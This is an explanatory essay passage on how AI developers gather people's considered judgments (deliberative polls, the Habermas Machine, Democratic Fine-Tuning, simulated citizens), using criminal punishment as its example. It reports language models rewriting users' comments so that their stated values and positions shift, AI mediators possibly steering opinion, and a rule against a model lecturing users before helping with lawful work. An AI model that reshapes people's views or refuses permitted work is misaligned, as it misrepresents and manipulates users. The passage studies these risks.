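Participants saw between 5 and 20 requests on subjects where people disagree about the ideal answer. For each request, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking, and scored and wrote criteria for a good answer. They did not read the Spec. Having to give reasons may have made them think more carefully, but they worked alone and had no briefing. They were more like NVIDIA's paid raters, who also wrote explanations, than the participants in a deliberative poll.

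OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure may slightly overstate how well the Spec matches people's views, because the ranking model had already learned from human preferences and may have used them to interpret vague rules.

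OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a model looked for patterns in the rankings, proposed changes to the Spec and tested whether they improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked them against participants' reasons. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want the chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher cannot read every response once many more people take part.

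OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. It did not ask participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant. It concedes that participants judged each case in isolation. For example, someone might approve of erotic writing without considering how the same rule would affect children. OpenAI concludes that better methods would give people more context and time to deliberate.

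### A weekend of discussion about chatbots

Meta's approach was much closer to the 1994 crime poll. In October 2023 it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, to hold a deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people took part in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. A comparison group of another 1,108 people completed both surveys but did not deliberate.

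Participants received briefing materials, checked by an advisory committee, that gave arguments for and against 38 proposals. They talked in small groups by video and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. Software moderated the groups by managing the queue of speakers, prompting quiet people to talk and intervening when someone was rude.

The share who thought AI has a positive impact rose in every country.

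| Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |

These changes are modest, and discussion may not explain all of them. The share of participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot also rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, so some people may have come to view AI more favorably because they had tried it. Only 39 percent of those invited to the forum took part, while 74 percent of the comparison group completed the final survey. As in earlier deliberative polls, those who came may have been easier to persuade. Meta also sells AI products and chose the four countries, so the independence of the briefings matters.

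The Stanford researchers point out that an opinion can be a considered judgment even if it did not change, because participants kept it after hearing the arguments against it. By that standard, the forum produced considered judgments on all 38 proposals, including many on which the averages hardly changed.

The proposals covered questions such as whether a chatbot should say that it is a chatbot, remember past conversations or take part in a romantic relationship. None of them covered how it should judge someone who has done wrong, so a developer could not learn from them what Ruth would want a chatbot to say about a burglar.

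### The Habermas Machine

Of these methods, only Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine has produced a result that bears directly on punishment. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement by reasoning together under fair conditions. The system mediates between people who never talk to each other. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

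Groups of about five people considered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure had four main steps.

1. Each person had five minutes to write a private opinion, which averaged 65 words.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The system then held a simulated election among the drafts.
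3. People rated and ranked the leading drafts, and wrote a private criticism of the winner.
4. The system used the criticisms to write new drafts, and people voted again.

In a separate comparison, participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56 percent of the time. The mediators were other participants with some training and a financial incentive, not professionals. A better reason to take the system seriously is that people preferred statements revised in response to their criticisms, even in an experiment where they didn't know whether the machine had seen those criticisms.

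Tessler and colleagues also asked people for their positions before and after mediation. They measured agreement within a group as the percentage on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. On average, the score rose by about eight points. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent. People in a comparison group, who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, did not move closer together.

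The researchers then recruited 200 people representative of the UK population for a virtual citizens' assembly, which met for three one-hour sessions in spring 2023. One of its nine questions was about prison. Before the assembly, 60 percent of participants agreed that "we should be trying to reduce the number of people in prison", and afterwards 75 percent did.

This shift is in the same direction as the one in Manchester in 1994, although these participants received no briefing, met no experts and never spoke to each other. Reading and criticising a statement that combined several people's reasons may have been enough to change their views. But the assembly had no comparison group that answered the prison question twice without the machine, the researchers looked for such shifts only in an exploratory analysis, and nobody asked the participants again months later.

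The question also measures punitive attitudes imperfectly. Ruth could think the courts are too lenient and still want fewer people in prison, because she hopes fewer people will commit crimes.

The assembly's opinions moved left on some questions but not on others. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42 to 57 percent. Opinion on Brexit did not change.

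Agreement may be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it. A group of five might endorse a statement that sentences should be "fair and proportionate" while disagreeing about whether a burglar should get probation or three years in prison. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can also record disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the debate rather than as their own view.

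### Interviews about values

The methods so far mostly record what people want. Democratic Fine-Tuning, devised by a research group called the Meaning Alignment Institute, is meant to record why they want it. It was one of ten projects OpenAI funded in 2023 under its Democratic Inputs programme.

*Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* describes the process. A participant sees a contentious request to a chatbot and tells an interviewing chatbot what the answer should take into account. The interviewer asks questions until it can write a short "values card" that the participant accepts. The participant then sees cards from other people and chooses the wisest. Finally, they may say that another person's value is more comprehensive than their own, meaning that a chatbot following it would not also need theirs.

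These choices form a "moral graph", in which arrows lead from one value to another that people consider wiser in a given situation. Suppose Ruth writes on her card about burglary that the answer should consider the victim's sense of safety. She then decides that her neighbour has a wiser card, which is about making the victim safe by stopping the burglar from doing it again. The neighbour in turn prefers a probation officer's card about finding out why the burglar stole. The designers suggest that a developer could count Ruth as supporting the probation officer's value, because she trusted her neighbour's judgment on this subject. That may lead to wiser answers, but it counts Ruth as supporting a card she has never seen.

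The designers tried the method on 500 Americans, using three divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. According to *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), participants overwhelmingly endorsed their own cards and said they left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. These self-reports do not measure how far participants' judgments moved, and people can feel that an interview has clarified their values when it has partly changed them. For training, the designers plan to have a reward model find the relevant part of the graph and check whether an answer reflects the wisest values there.

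Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment instead builds a separate reward model for each person. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested it in two studies with a total of 30 people from the University of Waterloo in Canada. In the first, 21 participants watched a simulated agent collect apples on a grid divided into four orchards and said whether it behaved respectfully. In the second, nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident.

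The chatbot showed each person a few examples and asked for an explanation, then guessed which features mattered to them and suggested others. In an example from the earlier *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), a user seems to care only about whether the agent stays in its own orchard, so the chatbot asks about picking up rubbish and stealing apples, which gives the user a chance to reconsider. The system then shows more examples that are hard for its reward model to judge.

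Each participant then labelled 50 new scenarios, and Blair and colleagues checked how well that person's reward model predicted a sample of those labels. They compared their system with a similar one that collected explanations without the reflective dialogue.

| Study | With reflection | Without reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Respectful behaviour (21 people) | 68% | 59% |
| Self-driving car (9 people) | 65% | 53% |

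The dialogue helped, but the study's design doesn't show how. People labelled the scenarios only after the conversation, so the system with reflection had access to a discussion that may have shaped their answers. The system may have found out what people already thought, or it may have changed their minds and then predicted their new views. Labels collected before the conversation would have distinguished these explanations.

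Reflection also did not always produce the most accurate predictions. In the car study, a simple model trained on 30 labelled examples from one person correctly predicted 79 percent of that person's choices, better than the dialogue system, which had used six examples. When judgments are easy to collect and fairly consistent, collecting more of them may be more useful than discussing a few.

### When the assistant changes the message

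Blair and colleagues interviewed their participants and found that the chatbot's suggestions had shaped several people's definitions of respect. That can be useful, since a good question may remind someone of something they had overlooked. But the choice of questions, like the choice of facts in a briefing, can sway the answer. If a chatbot asks Ruth about the burglar's age but never about the victim's fear, she may come to favor a milder punishment and think she reached that view on her own.

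Rewriting people's comments is riskier than asking them questions. *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics* (Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha, 2026) studied 465 people in India and the United States. Some wrote comments on same-sex marriage or Islam, which GPT-4 then rewrote to be more constructive. The prompt included each writer's country and position, but GPT-4 still weakened conservative values such as tradition and security, strengthened concern for other people's welfare, and often moved the comment towards a neutral or supportive position. One Indian participant wrote that same-sex marriage would affect the country's heritage and culture, and GPT-4 changed this to say that legalisation "wouldn't necessarily impact India's culture or heritage".

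New readers then chose between original and rewritten comments without knowing which was which. People who opposed same-sex marriage or Islam felt that the originals matched their values better, while supporters preferred the rewritten versions. Making the comments polite had removed part of the opponents' argument. The experiment did not cover punishment, and newer models may do better, but such a model might also soften a demand for retribution.

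Democratic Fine-Tuning does some of this on purpose. It does not count motives such as "making the suckers pay" as values, so the interviewer looks for a more sympathetic value behind them, such as "taking agency over my situation". The participant has to agree that the new wording captures what they meant. Still, a person who believes that burglars deserve to suffer may hold that belief as a principle of justice, not as a clumsy way of asking for safety. A process that always translates such beliefs into something else will underestimate support for retribution.

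The Habermas Machine has stronger safeguards, because people vote on its drafts and can criticise them in writing. Tessler and colleagues also tested whether groups moved towards positions that the machine's statements favoured, and found no significant link in either the assembly or the earlier experiments. Minorities averaged 29 percent of a group, but their opinions had a weight of 36 percent in the revised statements. These tests reduce the worry about steering but do not rule out a small effect, since the one in the assembly used only about 125 observations.

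People also readily adopt a machine's wording. In two thirds of rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than what they had written. The statement may have captured their view more accurately, or they may have settled for it because it read well.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, discuss adding an AI adviser to help people learn about a subject or put their views into words before the group stage. They warn that one-to-one coaching carries extra risks of manipulation. They also see an advantage in keeping participants apart, since nobody has to worry about what the others will think. Separation would remove the politeness that may have inhibited people in face-to-face discussions of punishment, but also the chance to build trust.

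### Cost and coverage

For the 2023 forum, pollsters interviewed 16,344 people to find 1,545 who would give up a weekend, and this produced opinions on 38 proposals. By contrast, NVIDIA's raters produced more than 40,000 comparisons of chatbot answers.

The Habermas Machine is much cheaper per question. If five people spend 15 minutes each on a question, 40,000 questions would take 50,000 hours. At $15.50 an hour, the minimum Huang and colleagues paid their raters, that comes to $775,000, which a leading AI company could easily afford. But this estimate leaves out the cost of writing and checking balanced briefings on thousands of subjects, and the time participants would need to read them.

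AI can't remove all of this burden. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that an AI mediator can combine far more opinions than a human could, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Larger groups also create new problems, and the original experiments used groups of no more than five. Nobody can easily verify a summary of 1,000 opinions, so Tessler and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in stages. People could then check the statement from their own table. However, the final statement might be so bland that everyone can accept it.

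No collection of judgments will cover every request that a chatbot receives. A constitution applies to new situations because its principles are general, but the model then has to decide what "fair" means for a burglar. Democratic Fine-Tuning argues that constitutions are too short for this and that models need something more like case law. Its moral graph can cover many specific situations, but a model still has to decide which ones resemble the new case. For example, the values people expressed when considering a first-time burglar may not apply to a man with seven convictions.

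Asking more people the same few questions gives a better estimate of opinion on those questions, but the model still has to extrapolate to other questions. For punishment, a developer might learn more from smaller groups that each considered a different kind of case, with the cases chosen to vary in the offence, the offender's record and the harm to the victim.

### What reaches deployed models

OpenAI's survey is the most clearly connected to models that people use, because the company said it would include the adopted changes in the next release of the Model Spec. OpenAI staff chose the changes and were less likely to adopt proposals that affected the highest-ranking rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company is still investing in collective alignment.

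Anthropic trained the public-constitution model as an experiment. It later added one principle from that research, on respecting the rights of people with disabilities, to the constitution for Claude 3, a family of models released in March 2024. This seems to be the most direct case of a principle from the public reaching a widely used model, and the principle came from a vote on short statements.

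Meta treats the results of its community forums as advice. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024), Jennifer Broxmeyer, a governance director at the company, says it publishes them so that other companies, researchers and governments can use them too. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) review the ten projects in OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme and encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. A company that organises a consultation usually chooses the questions, and it can ignore the answers.

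The Habermas Machine, Democratic Fine-Tuning and the Waterloo system are still research projects. Tessler and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would take part in good faith if real political decisions depended on the outcome. Some participants might exaggerate their views to move the group statement closer to their own position.

Deliberative polling has spread to more companies. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes an event in November 2025 at which 503 people in India and the United States considered how AI systems should act on users' behalf. Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the AI company Cohere took part alongside Meta. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab said that more companies would join a second forum in 2026, and the Collective Intelligence Project announced in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that it had joined too. The second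 forum is also about what AI agents should be allowed to do for their users, so it does not address how a model should judge offenders.

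## Can a model do the reflecting itself?

Language models can write fluent arguments on both sides of a moral question, but in tests so far they have failed to predict how people's views change after deliberation. Reasoning before answering seldom changes a model's moral verdicts, and it is unclear whether reasoning makes those verdicts milder or harsher. These limits matter because developers already leave much of the judging in training to models.

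### From eighty answers to a constitution

A model's values can come from sources other than internet text and human ratings. In 2021 Solaiman and Dennison, in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, showed that OpenAI could change GPT-3's behaviour with 80 carefully written answers to questions. They picked eight categories of sensitive topics and wrote down what position the model should take on each. Seventy of the questions covered broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, and the other ten covered topics on which the model had done badly, such as what makes a person beautiful. A professional writer composed answers of 40 to 340 words, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on them.

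Raters who didn't know which model wrote each answer judged that the retrained models followed the chosen positions more closely, and the largest model improved most. Training on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia reduced offensive language much less than the retraining did, so good prose alone could not explain the result.

A panel of citizens could realistically discuss 80 answers, so this method would suit considered judgments well. But Solaiman and Dennison chose the positions themselves, drawing on American and international human rights law. They warn that no single organisation should decide how models ought to behave everywhere.

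Constitutional training, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, relies on the model to apply written principles to new requests. The original method had four steps.

1. The model answers a request, criticises its answer in light of a principle, and rewrites it.
2. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers.
3. The model writes pairs of answers to further requests, and a model chooses the one in each pair that fits a principle better.
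4. Developers train a reward model on these choices and use its scores to train the language model further.

People still rated how helpful the answers were, but the model's choices replaced human ratings of harmfulness. Suppose a principle favours the fairer answer, and the model has to choose between probation and three years in prison for Ruth's burglar. The model relies on what it has already learned about fairness, so raw opinion in its pretraining text could still influence the choice, even if the people who wrote the principle had thought about it for months.

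Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic is moving from a simple list of principles to a document that explains why Claude should act in certain ways, in the hope that Claude will cope better with new situations. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the document to produce training data, including answers and rankings of answers. A model therefore does much of the work of applying reasons that humans wrote.

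### What OpenAI's rules say about moral judgment

OpenAI's Model Spec offers little direct guidance on how severely to treat offenders. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) organises the rules around five values, none of which is a theory of punishment: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care may come closest to mercy, since it includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). But those people include a burglar's victim as well as the burglar, and attending to both doesn't determine how severe the sentence should be.

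OpenAI is wary of taking sides on moral questions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that if models obeyed only the instructions they judged good for society, OpenAI would be deciding such questions on a very broad scale. OpenAI also wants models to avoid lecturing. For example, a model breaks the rules if it insists on an ethical justification before helping a user with a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI argues that more intelligent models will still need written guidance, because intelligence alone cannot settle trade-offs between values.

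*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the October update at length. The update instructs the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more deliberately. For instance, the model may point out that the user could later regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

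If Ruth asks for help with a letter demanding three years in prison for every burglar, a model following this rule could tell her what sentences burglars usually get. But it should not quietly change the demand to eighteen months because it predicts she would eventually agree.

### Predicting a judgment that nobody has reached

An older proposal would give such predictions a much larger role. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Paul Christiano, who later led alignment research at OpenAI, described related schemes in which an AI's goals depend on what a person would conclude after a very long deliberation under good conditions. The system would predict that conclusion, so nobody would have to carry out the deliberation.

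Predicting what people would think after reflection is a different task from predicting what they think now. Within a week, a pollster can check a model's prediction that 70 percent of people will call the courts too lenient. But there is usually no way to check its prediction of what the same people would think after a year of reading court files, questioning experts and arguing with one another. A model that became better at imitating Ruth's first answer might also become worse at predicting her considered one.

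Using a model to predict deliberations is attractive because a developer could get a result for every kind of burglary without paying people to deliberate for a weekend. Some supporters add that a committee would not need to meet if a model could predict its decision accurately, and that a predicted committee might be harder for an AI to manipulate than a real one.

One objection to having a model predict what people would conclude after long deliberation is that people would still have to check whether its predictions were accurate. There may also be no single conclusion to predict. If people reach different conclusions depending on what they read first or how someone frames an argument, the designer has to choose among possible deliberations. Long deliberation can also lead people astray, whether they think alone or in groups.

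### Can simulated citizens stand in for real ones?

Researchers can already test a more modest version of the idea. They give a model short descriptions of people, have it simulate those people reading or discussing something, and compare the results with those of a real deliberative poll.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, on South Korean policy questions. The simulated citizens' initial answers differed from those in national surveys by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. They were also too alike. When GPT-6 Sol answered the original questionnaire as two people of the same sex, age group, education and region, it chose the same pair of options almost half the time, while real people with matching profiles did so less than a tenth of the time.

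On a question about how to solve environmental problems, 54 percent of real respondents preferred stronger penalties and enforcement to voluntary efforts, compared with 43 percent of GPT-6 Sol's simulated citizens. When the model answered without simulating anyone, it was milder than the public, at least on this question, and preferred penalties only 18 percent of the time.

Jang and colleagues then placed the simulated citizens in groups of six for three rounds of debate, and between 35 and 50 percent changed sides. In five of the six models, the groups ended up with nearly the same views as after the debate when each citizen instead wrote three contributions without seeing anyone else's. Most of the apparent persuasion therefore did not depend on the other citizens' arguments.

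The most direct comparison used a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Jang and colleagues used the records of real survey respondents to create 498 simulated participants for each of six models. Among real participants who took a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0 percent at the start, 59.3 percent after they had studied the arguments, and 59.2 percent after three days of deliberation. Among simulated participants, initial support ranged from 29 to 89 percent across the models. After they read summaries of the arguments and debated them, a majority in each model wanted to stop construction.

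The simulated session was much less detailed than the real one, which had moderators, expert presentations and time for questions. That may partly explain why the simulation didn't match the final result, but it can't explain why the starting opinions were wrong.

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) ran a similar test using America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 registered voters. Five models answered questions as participants, once without a briefing and once after reading balanced policy material. Five of the questions asked about supporters of the other party, such as whether they were thinking clearly. The table shows the average change on a 0 to 10 scale, where a positive number means more hostility.

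| Respondents | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

Three models moved in the right direction but five to seven times too far, one hardly moved, and GPT-5.1 moved the wrong way. The comparison isn't exact, because the real participants had also talked to one another, while the models had only read. But when Wali and Tayyab replaced the policy briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 points for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, over three times the change in real participants. A model can therefore produce a plausible softening of opinion without reading anything relevant.

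Neither study tested criminal sentencing. The errors also differ between models, so a developer could not fix them with a single correction, such as halving every predicted change.

### Does reasoning first change the verdict?

A developer could also let the model reflect for itself instead of training it to imitate the public. Many current models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, compared five models with this reasoning on and off, or nearly off in one case. Each model judged 100 scenarios, ranging from runaway trolleys to predictive policing, by giving a yes-or-no verdict and naming the ethical theory behind it.

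| Model | Verdict changed | Named theory changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% |

In every model, reasoning changed the stated justification more often than the verdict. Some of these changes are probably noise, because the models sometimes changed both their verdicts and their justifications when Madur repeated a question in the same mode. Qwen wrote an average of 2,639 word fragments of reasoning before answering, while Claude wrote only 33, about one sentence, which left it little chance to reconsider.

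Reasoning brought some signs of improvement. With it, DeepSeek's verdicts depended on details such as a person's race or age in only one of ten sets of scenarios, down from three without it. Reasoning also brought the models' verdicts somewhat closer together on the 21 scenarios that had divided them. But Madur did not measure whether the verdicts became milder or harsher, and models can agree with one another while all differing from informed people. In the game about unfair shares, the two models that reasoned before answering still punished more than people did.

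More reasoning does not guarantee steadier judgment. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models, and their verdicts still depended substantially on how the researchers asked for them. One, QwQ-32B, repeatedly interrupted its own reasoning with "but wait", yet it changed 26.9 percent of its verdicts after superficial changes to the text, more than the other models did. Across the wider study, verdicts switched from blaming the narrator to excusing them about four times as often as the reverse. This is a kind of leniency, but it might favour whoever tells the story, whether burglar or victim.

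Reasoning seems to affect whether a model acts on its own moral judgments. In *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), two open models, Llama-3.1 and OLMo-3, made choices that conflicted with the moral judgments they gave when asked. Telling them to think about what was at stake before acting brought their choices closer to those judgments, more so than an equally long task with no moral content. In OLMo-3, just naming the relevant norm produced about a third of the effect. This kind of reflection makes a model apply its views more consistently, including any harsh views it has on burglary.

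### When models discuss a case

Discussion can change models' moral judgments. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas to consider alone and in groups of two or three. All six found it more acceptable to harm one person directly to benefit others when they discussed the dilemma in a group. Human groups show a similar shift, though Keshmirian and colleagues found that the mechanism differs. The dilemmas were not about what punishment anyone deserved, so the result doesn't show whether discussion would lead models to give a burglar a longer sentence.

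The result also depends on which models take part. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate (2025)* describes debates about everyday disputes between pairs of models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. In the first round, GPT found the person describing the dispute blameless in about 80 percent of cases, compared with just over half for Claude and Gemini. Most pairs of verdicts agreed at once. When they did not, the format of the debate influenced how the models reached agreement. A developer who appoints a panel of models therefore influences its conclusions by choosing the members and the rules of discussion.

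### Telling an accurate simulation from a fluent one

The quality of the arguments in a simulated debate is a poor test of whether the resulting opinions are accurate. Jang and colleagues had two other models rate the debates for justification, respect and responsiveness to others. Debates in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well on most measures as those in which someone did. A developer reading the transcripts would have found reasons, courtesy and replies to objections, and would have needed the real poll to see that the opinions were wrong.

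A useful test for punishment would use new deliberations on sentencing, whose results could not be in the model's training data. Researchers would record the model's predictions before the participants met, then compare them with what the participants decided. Old polls are less suitable because all six of Jang's models could already name the side that had won the reactor poll, though they still failed to simulate the poll, even when the researchers gave the plant a fictional name.

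The test would need several questions, because a model could get one right by predicting that everyone becomes more lenient. Support for stiffer sentences fell among participants in Manchester, but support for the death penalty did not. A model that had learned only that deliberation makes people more lenient would have got the first result right but wrongly predicted a fall in support for the death penalty. Researchers should also check whether the model predicts which people change their minds, since errors about individuals can cancel out in the average.

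People's considered judgments can also help check how a model influences its users. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes judging the opinion changes that chatbots cause against those that occur in deliberative polls. This still requires people to deliberate, but it leaves the final judgment to them.

Even a model that passed such tests could be trusted only on deliberations like the ones researchers had checked. If it correctly predicted what people would think about burglary after a weekend of discussion, it might still be wrong about what they would think after a year, or about their views on rape. The longer and more ideal the imagined deliberation, the less human evidence there is to check the model's predictions against.

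## Should considered judgments outrank first reactions?

Considered judgments should count for more than first reactions when the first reactions rest on a factual mistake. The case for this is weaker when people disagree only about how much punishment an offender deserves, because facts alone cannot settle that. Reflection often leads people to favor milder punishment, but that is not a reason to trust it.

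### The case for reflection

The best-known argument for trusting considered judgments comes from the philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls assumes that people judge badly when, for example, they are frightened or upset, or stand to gain from the answer, so judgments they make free of these influences should be a better guide to their sense of justice. He also assumes that any judgment can be revised. People should compare their judgments about cases with their general principles, and adjust whichever seem less secure until the two fit together. Rawls calls the result reflective equilibrium.

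Ruth's complaint that courts are lenient should not count for less than the eighteen-month sentence she chose just because the complaint is more general. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, people have considered judgments about everything from particular situations to first principles. But if Ruth learned that local judges usually give burglars like this one two years, her two views would conflict and she would have to change one.

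Rawls's conditions do not include a briefing or a group discussion, so Ruth could meet them alone at home. *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, by Rechnitzer and Schmidt, argues for dropping the conditions because the method becomes stronger if people include their doubtful judgments and test them along the way. On this view, Ruth can include her angry reaction to a burglar, but it has to withstand that testing.

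Other philosophers start from what people want. They assume that wants depend partly on beliefs, and that a want based on a mistake has less authority than one that would survive correction. In 1979, Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of them, reasoning without error, would want their actual self to want. The economist John Harsanyi argued that social policy should serve people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully.

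These theories fit punishment awkwardly. If a man wants to drink from a bottle that he doesn't know contains petrol, better information shows what is good for him. But Ruth's sentence falls on the burglar, and what she would want if fully informed does not show what he deserves. Harsanyi also excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, which he would not have needed to do if he had expected information to remove such preferences.

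Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is also based on what people would want if they were more like the people they wish they were. It further requires that an AI could work out humanity's improved wishes and that these would agree enough for the AI to act on them. Nobody has shown that views on punishment would converge like this, and in most of the Manchester groups views became more varied.

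### Milder is not the same as better

None of these arguments implies that reflection should lead people to favor milder punishment. A reader who already thinks that courts overuse prison may see support for stiffer sentences fall after a weekend of discussion and conclude that the discussion worked. That reasoning is circular, because the reader judges the discussion by its result and then cites the discussion as support for that result.

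How much reflection can correct someone's preferred sentence depends on why they prefer it. Suppose Ruth gives the burglar twelve months because she thinks he deserves them, and six more because she thinks the extra time will deter other burglars. If she reads convincing evidence that it won't, she has a reason to drop to twelve. Her neighbour, who thinks any burglar deserves three years, could accept the same evidence and still want three years. Ruth's new answer is better than her old one by her own standards, but the evidence does not show that it is better than her neighbour's.

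Evidence that a process improved people's judgment should count equally whether they became harsher or milder. A panel might discuss men who control and isolate their partners, with most members favouring a fine at first and prison by the end. A campaigner for shorter sentences might suspect manipulation. The organisers could reply that members had underestimated the harm to victims and now knew more about it, that defence lawyers as well as victims' groups had approved the briefing, and that members could explain the case for a fine. This reply would be stronger if members had answered in private and a second panel, with different organisers, had reached the same view.

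The Manchester poll, with its opposing experts and separate questionnaires, does fairly well by this standard. Telling people what prison costs just before they choose a sentence does worse, because they are given only one consideration and can't question it. A developer has little reason to treat the shorter sentences people then choose as considered judgments. Some facts, such as a burglar's previous convictions, make people harsher, so a developer who accepts softer views after a fair briefing should accept harsher ones too.

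### Are first reactions less real?

Hutton argues that punitive attitudes exist alongside more tolerant ones, and *Information and punitiveness* adds that people often hold the punitive ones strongly and sincerely, whatever their source. If so, a weekend of discussion may only bring out someone's more tolerant side rather than uncover what they really think.

However, an attitude can be sincere without being the one that should guide a decision. A man can sincerely want longer sentences because he mistakenly believes that most convicted burglars avoid prison. The objection is stronger if he is still angry after learning the correct figures.

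In *The Affects of Punishment*, Loader criticises the view that anger at lenient courts comes largely from a lack of information, which he calls the "cognitive deficit" model. When reformers complain that media and popular pressure have distorted penal policy, he asks what it has been distorted from. He also thinks many people have an emotional, even pleasurable, attachment to prison that facts alone are unlikely to weaken.

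Loader favours public forums in which citizens can tell their stories, voice their anger and have others examine it. He does not conclude that governments should obey this anger, but he also does not want to leave penal policy to experts, which he thinks would only make people angrier. He describes the forums as a wager and accepts that they might go wrong.

For AI training, his argument is a reason to record angry answers rather than discard them as noise. A chatbot trained only on what calm, well-informed people think about burglary might be little help to someone who has just been burgled.

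### Who chooses the facts, and who takes part?

People who select the information given to the public can steer the result, and some of them want a particular one. McNeil suggests that the lessons in his guide for charities could also interest people who want to challenge punitive attitudes to immigration and "other beliefs that are based on prejudice". Readers who use the guide that way will already have decided which opinions need changing.

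But newspapers and ranking algorithms influence first reactions too, usually without anyone checking them for balance. Critics can at least inspect a written briefing. Organisers could ask opposing groups to each write half of it, or give different briefings to randomly chosen halves of the participants. If the two halves reached very different views, the organisers would know that the result depended heavily on who wrote the briefing.

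It is also doubtful that a few hundred people who deliberated can speak for millions who did not. A randomly sampled panel may show roughly what other people would think after deliberating, but those people have not deliberated and may reasonably object to a policy based on the panel's conclusions. *Deliberation is no silver bullet for the ‘problem’ of populism*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, notes that very few studies have examined how deliberative forums affect the wider public. It also reports that people with populist views are more likely than others to support such forums and are just as satisfied after taking part. These findings make the forums look less like a project of the educated elite.

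Organisers can treat a panel's conclusion as advice that the public may reject. A developer could publish what a panel decided about burglary and why, then survey people who had read the reasons but had not attended the panel. If most of them disagreed, the panel's judgment might still be better informed, but the developer could not present it as the public's view.

### Should punishment follow shared intuitions?

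The American law professor Paul Robinson argues in *Empirical Desert* that criminal law should follow ordinary people's sense of justice because it needs moral credibility to control crime, and loses that credibility when punishments conflict with what the community thinks is just. "Empirical desert" is his name for what the community believes offenders deserve, which may differ from what moral philosophers think they deserve.

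Robinson and Darley (2007) add in *Intuitions of Justice* that most judgments about serious wrongdoing may be intuitive rather than reasoned, yet nuanced and widely shared. This seems to support relying on some first reactions, but not necessarily all of them.

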